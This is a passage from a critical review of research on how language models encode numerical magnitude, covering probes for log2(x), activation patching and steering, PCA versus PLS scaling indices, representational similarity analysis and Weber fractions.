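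Brain imaging gives similar but less direct evidence for people. Piazza and colleagues showed adults sets of 16 or 32 dots for several minutes, until the response in the parietal cortex weakened. They then occasionally showed a different number of dots. The response recovered more when the new number was further from the old one, and the recovery curves for 16 and 32 had a similar width on a logarithmic axis.

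Gallistel argues that even recordings from neurons can't distinguish between the two models. If each neuron were an ideal detector for its preferred number, reading from a linear number line with scalar variability, its response curve would have exactly the lopsided shape that Nieder and Miller found. Dehaene replies that this adds a deeper linear code that nobody has observed, and that one could keep adding such codes forever. The logarithmic description of these neurons is simpler, which is a good reason to prefer it. But choosing the axis on which all the curves are equally wide assumes, as Fechner did for sensations, that equally distinguishable pairs of numbers are equally far apart.

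## Linear probes that recover the logarithm of a number

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) chose to have their probes predict log₂(x) rather than x, although the title suggests an evenly spaced number line. The line they recovered is therefore log-interval, with 10 as far from 20 as 100 is from 200.

### A linear readout of log x

Zhu and colleagues wrote 9,000 addition questions of the form "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They gave these to three open models, LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B, and fitted linear probes to the hidden states at every layer. One probe decoded the first number from the hidden state at that number's last digit, another did the same for the second number, and a third decoded the model's answer from the hidden state at the prompt's last token.

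The decoded values correlated strongly with the true ones from the first layer onwards. The probes also had a high R², the share of the target's variance that a probe explains on held-out data. But for numbers of 2 to 10 digits, the digit count alone explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm, so a probe could get a high R² by recovering only length. At the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions were nearly the same for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 they were close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues also trained control probes to predict a random number that had the same length as the numbers in the question but didn't appear in it. These probes did worse, so the original ones recover more than length.

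At every layer, fewer than half of the values decoded by the linear probes fell within 1% of the true number. An error of 1% is 0.014 on the log₂ scale, while the targets run from about 3 to 33, so a probe can often miss by more than 1% and still have an R² close to 1. Small neural networks with a hidden layer did no better than the linear probes.

Part of this imprecision may come from the type of probe. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested several probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer, for the numbers 0 to 999. A probe built from sine and cosine waves consistently beat both a linear probe and a logarithmic one like Zhu's, and it recovered nearly every number exactly in all but one of the models. But exact recovery is a hard test for a logarithmic probe,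 since its error must be below 0.06% for the result to round to 900. A logarithmic probe can therefore fail this test and still recover a number's approximate size.

"Linearly" in Zhu's title means that a weighted sum of activations is enough to recover log₂(x), and doesn't describe how the numbers are spaced. Zhu and colleagues took logarithms for numerical stability, because the values range widely, and did not fit probes to x for comparison. Their results therefore show that log₂(x) can be recovered, but not that it fits better than x. Another direction in the same hidden states might encode x.

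Later papers describe the result in incompatible ways. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the common assumption that models represent numbers in a "uniform linear fashion". Cacioli says it found that linear targets worked better than logarithmic ones, but Zhu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### What a logarithmic line permits

Suppose a probe's output for n is log₂(n) + e, where e is the error. The decoded value is then n × 2^e, so a given e produces the same percentage error for every n. Deliberately shifting the output also multiplies the decoded value by a fixed factor, so an increase of 1 doubles it wherever it starts.

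| Number | Position, log₂(n) | Decoded value if the position is 0.25 too high | Decoded value after a step of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 11.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 119 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1,189 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 1,189,000 | 2,000,000 |

A logarithmic scale suits comparison and multiplication better than addition. Adding the positions of 10 and 20 gives the position of 200, not 30. If each doubling is one step, adding 10 moves 10 by a full step but 100 by only 0.14 of a step. To add numbers encoded this way, a model would have to undo the logarithm first, as Dehaene suggested a brain could do before subtracting.

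The result would also be approximate. For example, a 1% error in 5,678 + 1,234 = 6,912 would put the answer off by about 69. Zhu and colleagues added the two decoded numbers outside the model. The sums were rarely exact but stayed close to the right answer, except at late layers of the LLaMA-2 models. The models' own answers, by contrast, were sometimes far off.

Zero has no position on a logarithmic line, because log₂(n) falls without limit as n approaches 0. Positive fractions have positions (0.5 lies at −1), but negative numbers don't, so a model would need another feature to represent their sign. The logarithmic probe that Kadlčík and colleagues tested uses log(n + 1), which gives zero a position. However, equal ratios between small numbers then no longer correspond to equal distances, and the step from 1 to 2 is only about 59% as long as the step from 100 to 200. Zhu's addition questions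 contain no zeros or negative numbers, and the additional subtraction questions have only positive answers.

### Does the model use the line?

Zhu and colleagues used activation patching on Mistral-7B with four-digit additions, most of which it answers correctly. They replaced hidden states for the first number with states from a run in which that number was 9999. For 5678 + 1234, patching the state at the "5" at layer 8 changed the answer from 6912 to 10912, as if the first number were 9678. Patching the state at the "8" gave 6913, as if the first number were 5679.

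A probe can decode the whole number's size from the state at the last digit, but each digit affected the answer mostly by its own place value. If the model took the number's size from the last digit's state, patching that state should have moved the answer towards 9999 + 1234 = 11233. The number's size can also be decoded at later words in the question, but patching those words had almost no effect, except at the last token of the prompt, where patching changed the answer at late layers. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the model mostly stores these values without using them.

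They therefore tried to steer the answer by adding a vector of length 2 along the answer probe's direction at six consecutive layers, both at that token and at each token the model generated. Because the probe predicts a logarithm, this multiplies the decoded answer by a constant factor, which depends on the length of the probe's weight vector. At layers 14 to 19, the model's answer increased in 73% of cases, well above the rate for a control that rescaled the hidden state instead. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. Adding the same vector produced gibberish at layers 0 to 5 and left the answer unchanged at layers 25 to 30.

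Zhu and colleagues counted any larger answer as a success, so their experiment tests order. If the code is logarithmic, the same push should also multiply small and large answers by the same factor. They did not test this directly, but when they tried to move the decoded value by a chosen amount, the model kept its original answer. They suggest that adding a vector may take the hidden state outside the region that the model normally uses. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, rescaled the intervention to aim at particular numbers in Llama 3 8B and hit the target in under 1% of cases. The direction has some influence on whether an answer is larger, but nobody has used it to set the answer's value reliably.

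### Decimal and scientific notation

A representation of a number's size should be the same for 570 and 5.7 × 10². In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested this in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They generated 11,200 pairs of numbers with 2 to 9 digits, rewrote one number in each pair in scientific notation, and asked the models which was larger. Like Zhu and colleagues, they fitted linear probes to predict log₂(x) from the activations at the last token of each number.

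In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median relative error of 2.3%. This percentage is the median error in log₂, about 0.033, converted to a ratio (2^0.033 ≈ 1.023). An error of that size is about 2 at 100 and 23,000 at a million.

Probes trained on a single notation transferred poorly. One trained on ordinary notation had an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. Yuchi and colleagues explain that training on one notation underdetermines the probe, because many different probes fit that notation well and most of them needn't work on the other.

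The probe trained on both notations could succeed even if the model had no single line for both. If one direction tracked size only for ordinary notation and another only for scientific notation, the sum of the two would be a linear probe that works for both. Good transfer between the notations would have been evidence against this possibility.

The probes were also much less accurate on real text. Yuchi and colleagues trained and tested probes on 5,000 numbers from scientific papers. In Mistral-7B, R² fell to 0.51 and the median relative error rose to 19.06%, or about 0.25 in log₂, as shown in the table above. They suggest that the model may encode size in different directions for the many roles that numbers play in papers.

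Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found a related problem with sine-wave probes in Llama 3.2 1B. Probes trained on artificial maths prompts did not work on natural text, although probes trained on natural text worked on both. The 2.3% error is therefore best read as a result about one prompt format. On natural text, the sine-wave probes recovered numbers from 0 to 999 exactly in over 80% of cases in most layers of six models. The hidden states may therefore hold more precise information than a linear probe for the logarithm can extract.

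### Decoding the ratio directly

Two numbers can be compared by decoding each with a linear probe and checking which decoded value is larger. Yuchi and colleagues found that this method became unreliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than guessing when they differed by less than about 15%.

That is worse than expected from a 2.3% error. If the errors on the two numbers were independent and normally distributed, with a median size of 2.3%, the comparison would be right about 98% of the time for numbers 10% apart. The 2.3% figure comes from Mistral-7B's best layer and a version of the data that started from integers, while the comparison covers all seven models and numbers with decimal digits. Errors must have been larger or less regular in the comparison.

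A probe trained to predict log₂(a/b) directly from the last token of the question did better than comparing separately decoded numbers, in every model and at every ratio. Another probe at the same token predicted only which number was larger. It did about as well as the ratio probe in three models, and much better for close numbers in the other four. By this point, the hidden state seems to contain the result of a comparison, not just two noisy magnitudes.

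The decoded log ratio, log₂(a/b), also has a natural zero, unlike a position on the line. It is 0 exactly when a equals b, and multiplying every number by ten leaves it unchanged but shifts all the positions. One ratio can therefore meaningfully span twice as many doublings as another. For example, 10 to 40 spans two doublings and 10 to 20 spans one.

Yuchi and colleagues did not check whether a probe could decode the difference a − b equally well. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, using pairs of lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, they decoded the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths much more accurately than the difference. This is the direct test that Zhu's experiment lacked, but the choice of lengths favours the logarithm. The lengths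 ranged from a thousandth of a millimetre to nearly 10,000 kilometres, so a few enormous differences dominate any linear fit. Lengths within a factor of about ten of each other would be a fairer test.

### Probe accuracy and the models' own answers

The probe that predicts which number is larger was at least 93% accurate in all seven models Yuchi and colleagues tested. The models' own answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time when the prompt included one worked example. The table shows these results, along with the accuracy of the models' answers after two kinds of further training.

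| Model | Probe | Own answers | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4% | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8% | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4% | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5% | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
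| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The models answered every question correctly when both numbers were in the same notation. Some of their failures with mixed notation have little to do with how they encode numbers. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example, and swapping the numbers in that example made it switch to the other position. More examples reduced this bias in several models. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, whose hidden states are not public, answered 94.2% correctly with one example.

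Comparing the probes' accuracy with that of the models' answers also favors the probes, since each probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs and each model saw one example. Fine-tuning the models, or training them further on the same task, removed much of this advantage and raised the average accuracy of their answers from 57.3% to 91.6%. Yuchi and colleagues then added a second training objective that rewarded hidden states from which a probe could tell which number was larger. The average rose to 94.8%, although Llama-3.1 got slightly worse.

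This suggests that making the comparison easier to decode can help a model learn to answer. The evidence about the logarithmic line is weaker, because rewarding accurate decoding of log₂(x) did not improve the answers. Yuchi and colleagues think this is because the probes for log₂(x) were already very accurate on these prompts. They also note that they did not alter hidden states while the model was answering, so their experiments don't show which of the decoded values the model uses.

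Sasaki and colleagues intervened in this way in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They searched for parts of the hidden state that correspond to chosen variables, replaced those parts with values from other questions, and checked whether the answer changed as it should if the model used those variables. Replacing the log ratio of the two numerals and the log ratio of the two units produced the expected answer more often than replacing the four logarithms separately or replacing the two lengths expressed in a common unit. This is better causal evidence for ratios than Zhu's steering, though each part had 512 dimensions and could hold much more information than a position on one line.

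The models' preferences, however, depended mostly on cruder, ordinal information. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, Sasaki and colleagues could explain 82% of the variance in how strongly the model preferred one answer from just two comparisons, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger. The log ratios explained 71%. When the two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, where exact ratios matter most, the two comparisons explained 76% and the log ratios 6%.

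## Principal components, and how the choice of projection changes the scale

Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes to the logarithm of each number, whereas principal component analysis (PCA) isn't fitted to a target. AlQuabeh and colleagues used PCA to look for a number line in six open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared this line with one fitted to the numbers themselves. The two methods gave very different spacings for the same models, so the scale a researcher finds depends partly on the choice of projection.

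### Numbers around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues sampled numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups of 40 around higher powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt was a pattern for the model to continue, such as "7=7, 95=95, 1003=1003, 112=". They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign, where the model is about to copy the number, and left out numbers the model copied wrongly. They then used PCA to place each number along the first principal component.

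They measured order with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when the positions rank the numbers perfectly and near 0 when position has no relation to size. They measured spacing with a scaling index, β. They averaged the positions within each group and fitted α·β^i to the gap between group i and the next, so β is the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next.

| Spacing | Positions of 10, 100 and 1,000 | Gaps | β |
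|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 100, 1,000 | 90, 900 | 10 |
| Square root | 3.2, 10, 31.6 | 6.8, 21.6 | 3.2 |
| Logarithmic | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| More compressed than a logarithm | 0, 1, 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |

Positions proportional to n^p give β = 10^p, so any β between 1 and 10 indicates compression, though less than on a logarithmic scale.

The index doesn't separate a number's size from its length. Each group around a higher power of ten contains 19 numbers below that power and 21 at or above it, so the average number of digits rises by exactly one from each of these groups to the next. A direction that encoded only the digit count would therefore give a β of almost exactly 1, and a ρ above 0.96 if the sample contained at least four lengths in equal proportions. For this reason, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings of letters, matched in length to the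 numbers and ranked as if the letters were digits in base 26.

### Results by model

The table shows results for PCA and for partial least squares (PLS), which fits its projection to the numbers. For each model and method, AlQuabeh and colleagues reported the layer where the projection explained the most variance.

| Model | ρ, PCA | ρ for letter strings, PCA | β, PCA | β, PLS | Layers, PCA and PLS |
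|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 18 and 17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 | 8 and 1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 | 3 and 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 | 3 and 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 1 and 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 4 and 6 |

PCA put the numbers in nearly the right order in five of the six models. It barely preserved their order in Llama-3.1-8B, so we can infer little about spacing from that model's β.

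Among the other five, only Mistral-7B came close to a logarithmic scale. In GPT-2 Large and Pythia, each tenfold step was little more than half as long as the one before. If this pattern continued indefinitely in Pythia, all numbers above 100 would take up only slightly more room than those from 10 to 100. These two models' scales are not log-interval, because equal ratios don't give equal distances. The PCA results therefore support compression in general, but not a single scale type for all the models.

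The letter strings make even the order harder to interpret. PCA ordered the strings almost as well as the numbers in Pythia and Mistral, and better than the numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia, the strings also had nearly the same β as the numbers (0.53 against 0.54), although random letters have no magnitude to compress. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the first component explained more of the variance for numbers (31 to 60%) than for letters (16 to 24%). But random strings differ in many arbitrary ways, which would lower the share due to length, so the higher share for numbers doesn't rule out length as the main thing that varies along the line.

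### Fitting the line to the numbers

Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the hidden states covary most with a target. If X contains the hidden states, one per row, and y contains the target values, both with their averages subtracted, the first PLS direction is proportional to Xᵀy (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026, *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*). This is a sum of the hidden states, each weighted by how far its target value is from the average.

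AlQuabeh and colleagues used the numbers themselves as the target, which gives the largest ones the most influence. The average of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 is 2,777.5, so their weights are about −2,768, −2,678, −1,778 and +7,223. The resulting direction runs roughly from the three smaller numbers towards the largest, which tends to widen the gap between 1,000 and 10,000 and increase β. With log₁₀(n) as the target, the weights would be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the largest and smallest numbers would have equal influence.

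β was higher with PLS than with PCA in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS distorts the spacing to match its target while PCA preserves it, and that only PCA reveals systematic compression. By their own index, however, PLS also found compression in five of the six models, since β was well below 10. The exception, Mistral's 14.87, has a standard deviation of 8.28 and so is compatible with a linear scale or a moderately compressed one.

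The comparison also mixes the effects of projection and layer. For Pythia, the PCA result comes from layer 8 and the PLS result from layer 1. GPT-2 Large gives the cleanest comparison because its two layers are adjacent. Its β doubled from 0.58 to 1.15, so the line went from much more compressed than a logarithm to slightly less compressed.

### One code, several scales

PCA is fitted without a target, but it is still a choice of readout. Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates, log₁₀(n) and n/10,000, and a researcher examined the numbers 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Four standard methods would give the following results.

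| Readout | β |
|---|---|
| Regression on log n | 1 |
| First principal component | about 1.1 |
| First PLS direction, fitted to n | about 1.2 |
| Regression on n | 10 |

Each readout is a weighted sum of the same two coordinates. PCA mostly follows the logarithm because that coordinate varies more over these four numbers. If the model multiplied the other coordinate by 100, PCA would mostly follow that one and produce an almost linear scale, even though the hidden state would contain the same information.

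Each hidden state in LLaMA-2-7B contains 4,096 values, so fitting a linear readout to 200 numbers means solving 200 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. If the 200 hidden states are linearly independent, an exact solution exists whatever values the researcher assigns to the numbers, whether n, log n, √n or a random shuffle of the numbers. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives the corresponding result for least-squares regression, which reproduces every training value in this situation.

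Random labels can be easy to fit even with many more examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but it also reached 71.2% when words were given random labels.

Testing the probe on numbers left out of the fitting removes much of this freedom. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) decoded historical years from word embeddings using a probe with an increasing number of principal components. When the number of components reached the number of training years, the error on those years fell to zero, but the error on other years peaked.

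Kadlčík and colleagues used a stricter control in the study that favoured sine-wave probes. They tested the probes on numbers whose embeddings were left out of training, and every type of probe scored zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers. The sine-wave probe's success is therefore informative, but its failure is less so, because it did badly on OLMo 2 32B even though that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

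AlQuabeh and colleagues report that their PLS lines explained 67 to 81% of the variance in the numbers, but they give no results for held-out numbers. A single PLS direction is much less flexible than a full regression, but the training values still determine where it points. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki therefore test PLS on held-out data.

In the two-coordinate example, the regressions on n and log n would both work perfectly on held-out numbers, because both scales are available. Finding out which one the model uses therefore requires an intervention.

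### Are some readouts privileged?

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give a reason to doubt that the first principal component deserves special weight because it explains the most variance. They describe a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complicated. It learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both out in the same way. In the layer before that, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. The top principal components separated the inputs clearly by the simple feature and barely at all by the complicated one.

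The spacing along a principal component can also mislead, because PCA need not preserve even spacing. Karkada and colleagues studied words that lie at even intervals along a continuum, such as years. They proved that if how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them, word embeddings trained on that text have principal components shaped like waves. If the first wave covered half a cycle between 0 and 10, the step from 5 to 6 would be about six times as long as the step from 9 to 10. A linear probe can still recover the evenly spaced years by combining several waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn more generally that PCA produces waves from smooth data even when nothing wave-like generated the data. Waves of this kind squeeze both ends of the line equally, so they don't explain a logarithmic scale.

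A better reason to prefer one readout over another is that the model's later layers use it. If equal steps along a direction had equal effects on the model's answers, researchers could treat that direction as an interval scale for the model, regardless of how much variance it explains.

Two studies intervened along PLS directions. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They found a PLS direction that predicted birth years and added it to the hidden state at the second name. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, adding this direction reversed the answer more often than adding a random one, though only in roughly the first half of the layers. The advantage was much smaller for questions about latitude, which Llama 3 8B answered only slightly better than chance. The models seem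 to use something along the birth-year direction, but yes-or-no answers can show only that its order matters.

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) gives some evidence about spacing because the model answers with a number. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B when the philosopher Karl Popper was born and shifted its hidden states along the first PLS direction for birth years. Without a shift, the model correctly answered 1902. The largest shift towards later years gave 1941. Towards earlier years, a shift of 40% of the maximum gave 1619, but one of 80% gave 1888. They also asked for the population of the German town of Zittau and shifted the hidden states along the first population direction. The smallest upward shift changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million. Larger shifts below half the maximum gave 1.3 billion, and all shifts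 of at least half the maximum gave 7.5 billion.

Across 100 people, the size of the shift and the answer had an average rank correlation of 0.84, so larger shifts usually gave later years. But equal shifts didn't give equal changes in the answer. Heinzerling and Inui take the jumps and plateaus in the answers along the population direction as a sign that activation space is not linear. They suggest that the jumps come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and from how common some numbers are in its training text. For example, 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion have been well-known population figures for China and the world. An evenly spaced internal line could therefore still produce uneven answers.

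Shifts along the birth-year direction also changed the years of death that the model gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, because people born later usually die later. But shifts along one property's direction generally affected other properties too, and Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions encode something like "small" or "large" for any quantity.

AlQuabeh and colleagues did not intervene along their PCA lines, but a later study by two of them and others, *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues), indirectly links such lines to behaviour. The researchers calculated β from PCA in nine models and found that those with less compressed lines compared numbers more accurately. They also counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four collections of training text. Models had a higher β where large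 numbers were less rare relative to small ones. These findings make it less likely that β is just an artefact of PCA, but both are correlations across a few models. Models that saw more large numbers might have learned to compare them better for reasons unrelated to the spacing.

### A logarithm from 1 to 100

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a logarithm directly with a straight line in *Numerosity VLM*, a study of how well seven vision-language models count objects in images. They gave the language model inside each one the prompt "The number is n." for every n from 1 to 100, took the hidden states at layer 12, and fitted both curves to the states' positions on the first principal component.

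| Language model | Share of variance | ρ | R², logarithm | R², line | Counting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 71.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 94% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 27.2% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 33% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 20.4% |
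| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 15.6% |

In the four systems that counted best, a logarithmic fit had an average R² of 0.95 and a linear fit had 0.73. A line would explain about 80% of the variance over this range even if the positions were perfectly logarithmic, so the 0.73 doesn't mean that the code is partly linear.

Digit count also favours the logarithm here. A code that only distinguished one-, two- and three-digit numbers would have an R² of about 0.55 with the logarithm and 0.27 with the line. Adding even spacing to such a code could raise its R² with the logarithm to at most about 0.91. The four stronger models all exceed this, so their spacing probably also shrinks as the numbers get larger within the same digit length. This is better evidence for a logarithmic line than the β values, which depend only on group averages around powers of ten.

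However, all four of these language models belong to the Qwen family and may share the pattern because they share an origin. The pattern is less regular in the weaker systems. The logarithm also fitted well in Qwen2.5-0.5B, although the system built on that model counted worst. In CLIP's text encoder, the line fitted better than the logarithm, but neither fitted well. In Vicuna-7B, the first component explained 94% of the variance but still ordered the numbers poorly, so most of that variance must reflect something other than size. Fu and colleagues describe their hidden-state evidence as correlational.

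### Range, layer and prompt

AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found linear codes because they looked at narrow ranges, over which a logarithm is nearly straight. Cacioli argues that a code that is logarithmic overall can be straight enough locally for linear probes to work. Range can't be the whole explanation. The first principal component for the numbers 0 to 99 is nearly linear in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, but Fu and colleagues found a logarithm over almost exactly the same range.

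A narrow range can also make a scale look compressed when it isn't. In a second experiment, AlQuabeh and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the birth years of celebrities, fitted a PLS line to the answers and found a β of 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. But they calculated this β from four groups of birth years, not from powers of ten. If the groups are evenly spaced, a linear code gives a β of 1. For births between 1800 and 2000, a logarithmic code gives about 0.97, because a line explains 99.98% of the variance of the logarithm over that range. A logarithm therefore can't explain a β of 0.50. The grouping might, if each group held the same number of people and recent births were more common. The later groups would then cover fewer years, and their averages would lie closer together even on a linear scale.

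The choice of layer can also affect comparisons between models. Fu and colleagues used layer 12 throughout, which is the last layer of CLIP's text encoder but only a third of the way through Qwen3-8B. Choosing the layer with the most variance, as AlQuabeh and colleagues did, avoids this problem but may select different kinds of information in different models.

The prompt affects how a model represents numbers, even when the model, layer and numbers stay the same. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, order, comparison and arithmetic. For most pairs of tasks, the main directions of variation in one task explained less than 20% of the variance in the other. The numbers kept a similar arrangement across tasks, but with slightly different spacing. The size effect, which makes 8 and 9 more alike than 1 and 2, appeared when the number completed a sentence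 such as "A number bigger than two is three" and when the model had to name the next number. It did not appear when the number completed "A number lower than two is one" or when the model had to name the previous number.

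## Weber's law tested in Llama, Mistral and Qwen

PCA and PLS each reduce a hidden state to a position on one line, and the choice of line affects the spacing between numbers. Cacioli avoided this choice by measuring the distances between whole hidden states. Cacioli also tested whether models follow Weber's law when they compare quantities, and whether they use the structure revealed by these distances.

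### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 20 is a quantity" and recorded the hidden state at each number's last token. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, Cacioli averaged over the five sentences to get one hidden state per number, which gave 325 distances between pairs of numbers.

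Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method used to interpret these distances, comes from neuroscience. A researcher tabulates how much a system's responses to each pair of stimuli differ, then compares the table with another. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), the most powerful use of RSA may be to compare different systems, such as the brains of two species or a brain and a neural network. The second table can also come from a hypothesis, as it did here. The distance between two numbers m and n should be proportional to |m − n| under a linear code, |log m − log n| under a logarithmic code, and |m^k − n^k|, for some exponent k, under a power-law code.

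The RSA score is a rank correlation over the 325 pairs. It depends only on how the pairs rank by distance, so it can stay high even if distances between hidden states level off for very different numbers. The method resembles difference measurement, which also starts from a ranking of gaps. But RSA measures how well two rankings agree overall and doesn't test the conditions under which a ranking guarantees an interval scale.

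In Llama's best layers, the distances had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one. The logarithmic prediction explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, and the linear prediction 14 to 32%. The logarithmic prediction fit better at all 16 layers in the second half of each main model, which Cacioli had chosen in advance as the primary layers. It also fit better at all 14 primary layers in Qwen, although its correlation there was lower, at most 0.79 before the final layer. The best-fitting power law had an exponent of about 0.01 in all three models, which is practically a logarithm over this range.

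Two controls make simpler explanations less likely. The logarithm accounted for 55 to 63% of the variance on its own, while the number of digits accounted for 8 to 15%. Small numbers are also more common in text, so Cacioli repeated the analysis with 26 nouns matched to the numbers in frequency. The distances between nouns followed their meanings and were almost unrelated to the nouns' frequency.

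The results were similar for 19 durations from one second to one year and 14 lengths from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, except that a power law often fitted durations better than a logarithm. These results are harder to interpret because the units changed as the quantities grew. Short durations would be far from long ones even if the hidden states only distinguished seconds from hours and days. Cacioli also found that the same quantity expressed in two different units was represented less similarly than two different quantities in the same unit.

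### A poor fit around 100

A logarithmic scale that fits well from 1 to 1,000 may fit poorly between neighbouring numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, applied RSA to narrower ranges in six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. For the integers from 4 to 20, the highest correlation with the logarithmic prediction was between 0.60 and 0.93, depending on the model. For 13 numbers from 70 to 130, it was only 0.14 to 0.44.

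Linear and logarithmic codes rank the pairs between 70 and 130 by distance almost identically, so these low correlations are evidence against any smooth number line in that range. A jump in distance where numbers gain a digit partly explains them. Adding a fixed amount to the predicted distance between numbers on opposite sides of 100 raised the highest correlations to between 0.32 and 0.68. A similar jump at 10 improved the fit at every primary layer of every model, but one at 15 made it worse. Llama has a single token for each of these numbers, so the jump can't come only from a change in the number of tokens. Much of the arrangement around 100 remains unexplained even with the jump included.

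### Weber fractions

Cacioli tested the models' behaviour by asking which of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", represents the larger quantity. The two quantities in each of the 1,500 pairs had a ratio between 1.05 and 3. People's Weber fractions for number are typically between 0.10 and 0.25.

| Model | Correct | Weber fraction | 95% confidence interval | Better predictor of accuracy |
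|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | ratio |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.8% | 0.53 | none given | difference |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 | ratio |

The Weber fractions for Llama and Qwen look similar to people's, but their uncertainty intervals are too wide to establish this. Qwen's interval even includes Mistral's value of 0.53. Llama's accuracy also rose much less with the ratio than a person's would, from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3. Under the logarithmic model of human comparison, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57% of the time at 1.05 and almost always at 3. Llama may often have misread expressions such as "three dozen", which would cause errors even between very different quantities, and a Weber fraction summarizes such errors poorly.

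Mistral scored only 50.0% when both numbers were digits and seemed to choose by position, probably because of the prompt. Cacioli uses this score to attribute Mistral's result to a failure to read out magnitudes for comparison, but the score is weak evidence about whether Mistral can compare numbers. The same paper reports that both main models answered nearly all digit comparisons correctly in the prompts for a patching experiment. In the categorical perception study, Mistral reached at least 99.9%.

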